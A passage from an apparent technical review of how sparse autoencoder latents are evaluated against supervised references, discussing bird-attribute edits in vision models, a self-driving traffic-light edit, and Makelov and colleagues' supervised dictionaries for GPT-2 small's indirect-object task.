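Human attributes may also not match the factors the network uses. One group of latents matched the label "orange upperparts", but three of its four strongest images showed birds with orange underparts. These are errors according to the labels, but if the vision model represents orange regardless of where it appears on the bird, the SAE may have correctly found a factor the model uses. Such latents would still pass the edit test if the edit gave orange upperparts to a bird that previously had no orange. They would also count as drift if they belonged to the group for orange underparts.

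The test also doesn't show whether the network uses a latent's direction to produce its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) looks at both the latents and the output of a driving model. After an edit turned green traffic lights red, a few SAE latents changed strongly and the planned path changed from driving forward to stopping. The route and the car's recent movement stayed the same, so the response must have come from the image. But the paper shows only two such edits, and the edit could have changed both the latents and the path without the latents causing the stop. Showing that they caused it would require changing the latents directly. When Mueller and colleagues changed single features in language models, each change often affected several concepts.

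### Dictionaries computed from labels

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) address the question of use more directly, although they work with a language model. Because the true dictionary is unknown, they compute a substitute from labels for a specific task and compare SAEs with it.

In their main task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went home, Tom gave a key to", where the right answer is "Ann". Earlier research had found that the model relies on three attributes: the answer, the repeated name, and the order of the two names. For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues compute a vector. The vector for the answer "Ann" is

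u(Ann) = average activation when the answer is Ann − average activation over all prompts

They then approximate each activation as the overall average plus one vector for each of the three attributes.

This supervised dictionary has to pass its own tests before it can serve as a reference. In one test, the researchers subtract the vector for Ann and add the vector for another name, such as Eve. They then compare the model's prediction with the one it makes when they insert the activation from a prompt that contains Eve. In the 2024 version of the study, Makelov and colleagues found that the two predictions agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. The test was less informative for the repeated name, because the predictions often agreed even without an edit.

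An SAE has no built-in vector for Ann, so an algorithm searches for which latents to remove and add to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the changed prompt. The main comparison allows two changes, as it does for the supervised dictionary. The algorithm can choose any latents, so an SAE can do well even if it divides the task differently from the researchers.

This freedom creates a loophole, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could replace the entire activation by swapping a single latent. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the activation each edit removes.

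The results depended heavily on the type of SAE and its training data. The 2024 version concluded that SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary, but it used basic SAEs with little tuning. A follow-up post, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, reported that better-tuned SAEs came close to it. In the 2025 version, TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary, and so were gated SAEs, which compute separately whether an atom is active and how strongly.

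These successful SAEs had trained only on sentences from the task. Basic SAEs trained on ordinary web text did much worse. In the 2024 experiments, researchers often had to change 32 or more of the web-text SAEs' latents to have a measurable effect. These SAEs performed about as well as SAEs trained on the task with atoms fixed at random starting values. In a smaller test on another language model, Makelov and colleagues used TopK SAEs trained on general stories, and changing up to eight latents had less effect than the supervised dictionary.

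A supervised reference can also show what an SAE has missed. One part of GPT-2 small stores both the answer and the repeated name, and removing either has a similar effect on the output. Across many settings, SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85 per cent of the answers, but for at most 10 per cent of the repeated names. The vectors for the answers were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names. Without the reference, someone inspecting the SAE would have seen many clear latents for answers and might not have noticed that the repeated names were missing.

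The approach takes considerable work because someone must first find out which attributes the model uses for a task. It has been easiest to apply to sentences that follow a fixed template. *SAGE* (2024) reduces some of this work by reusing SAEs across different parts of a model, and extends this kind of test to Gemma 2, a larger language model.

Another problem with applying it to photographs is that the attributes in CUB depend on the species. Averages isolate each attribute in the sentence task because the names and their order vary independently. Makelov and colleagues recommend linear regression when attributes are dependent, but regression still needs enough birds with unusual combinations of attributes.

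The synCUB pairs could supply those combinations. The average change in activation when a crown turns blue would give a reference direction that depends much less on species. Researchers could then test whether adding that direction to other images' activations changes a classifier's output in the same way as editing the crown, and whether changing a few SAE latents has the same effect. As a related next step, Klotz and colleagues suggest changing the matched latents to see whether they control the predictions of a classifier trained on the attributes.
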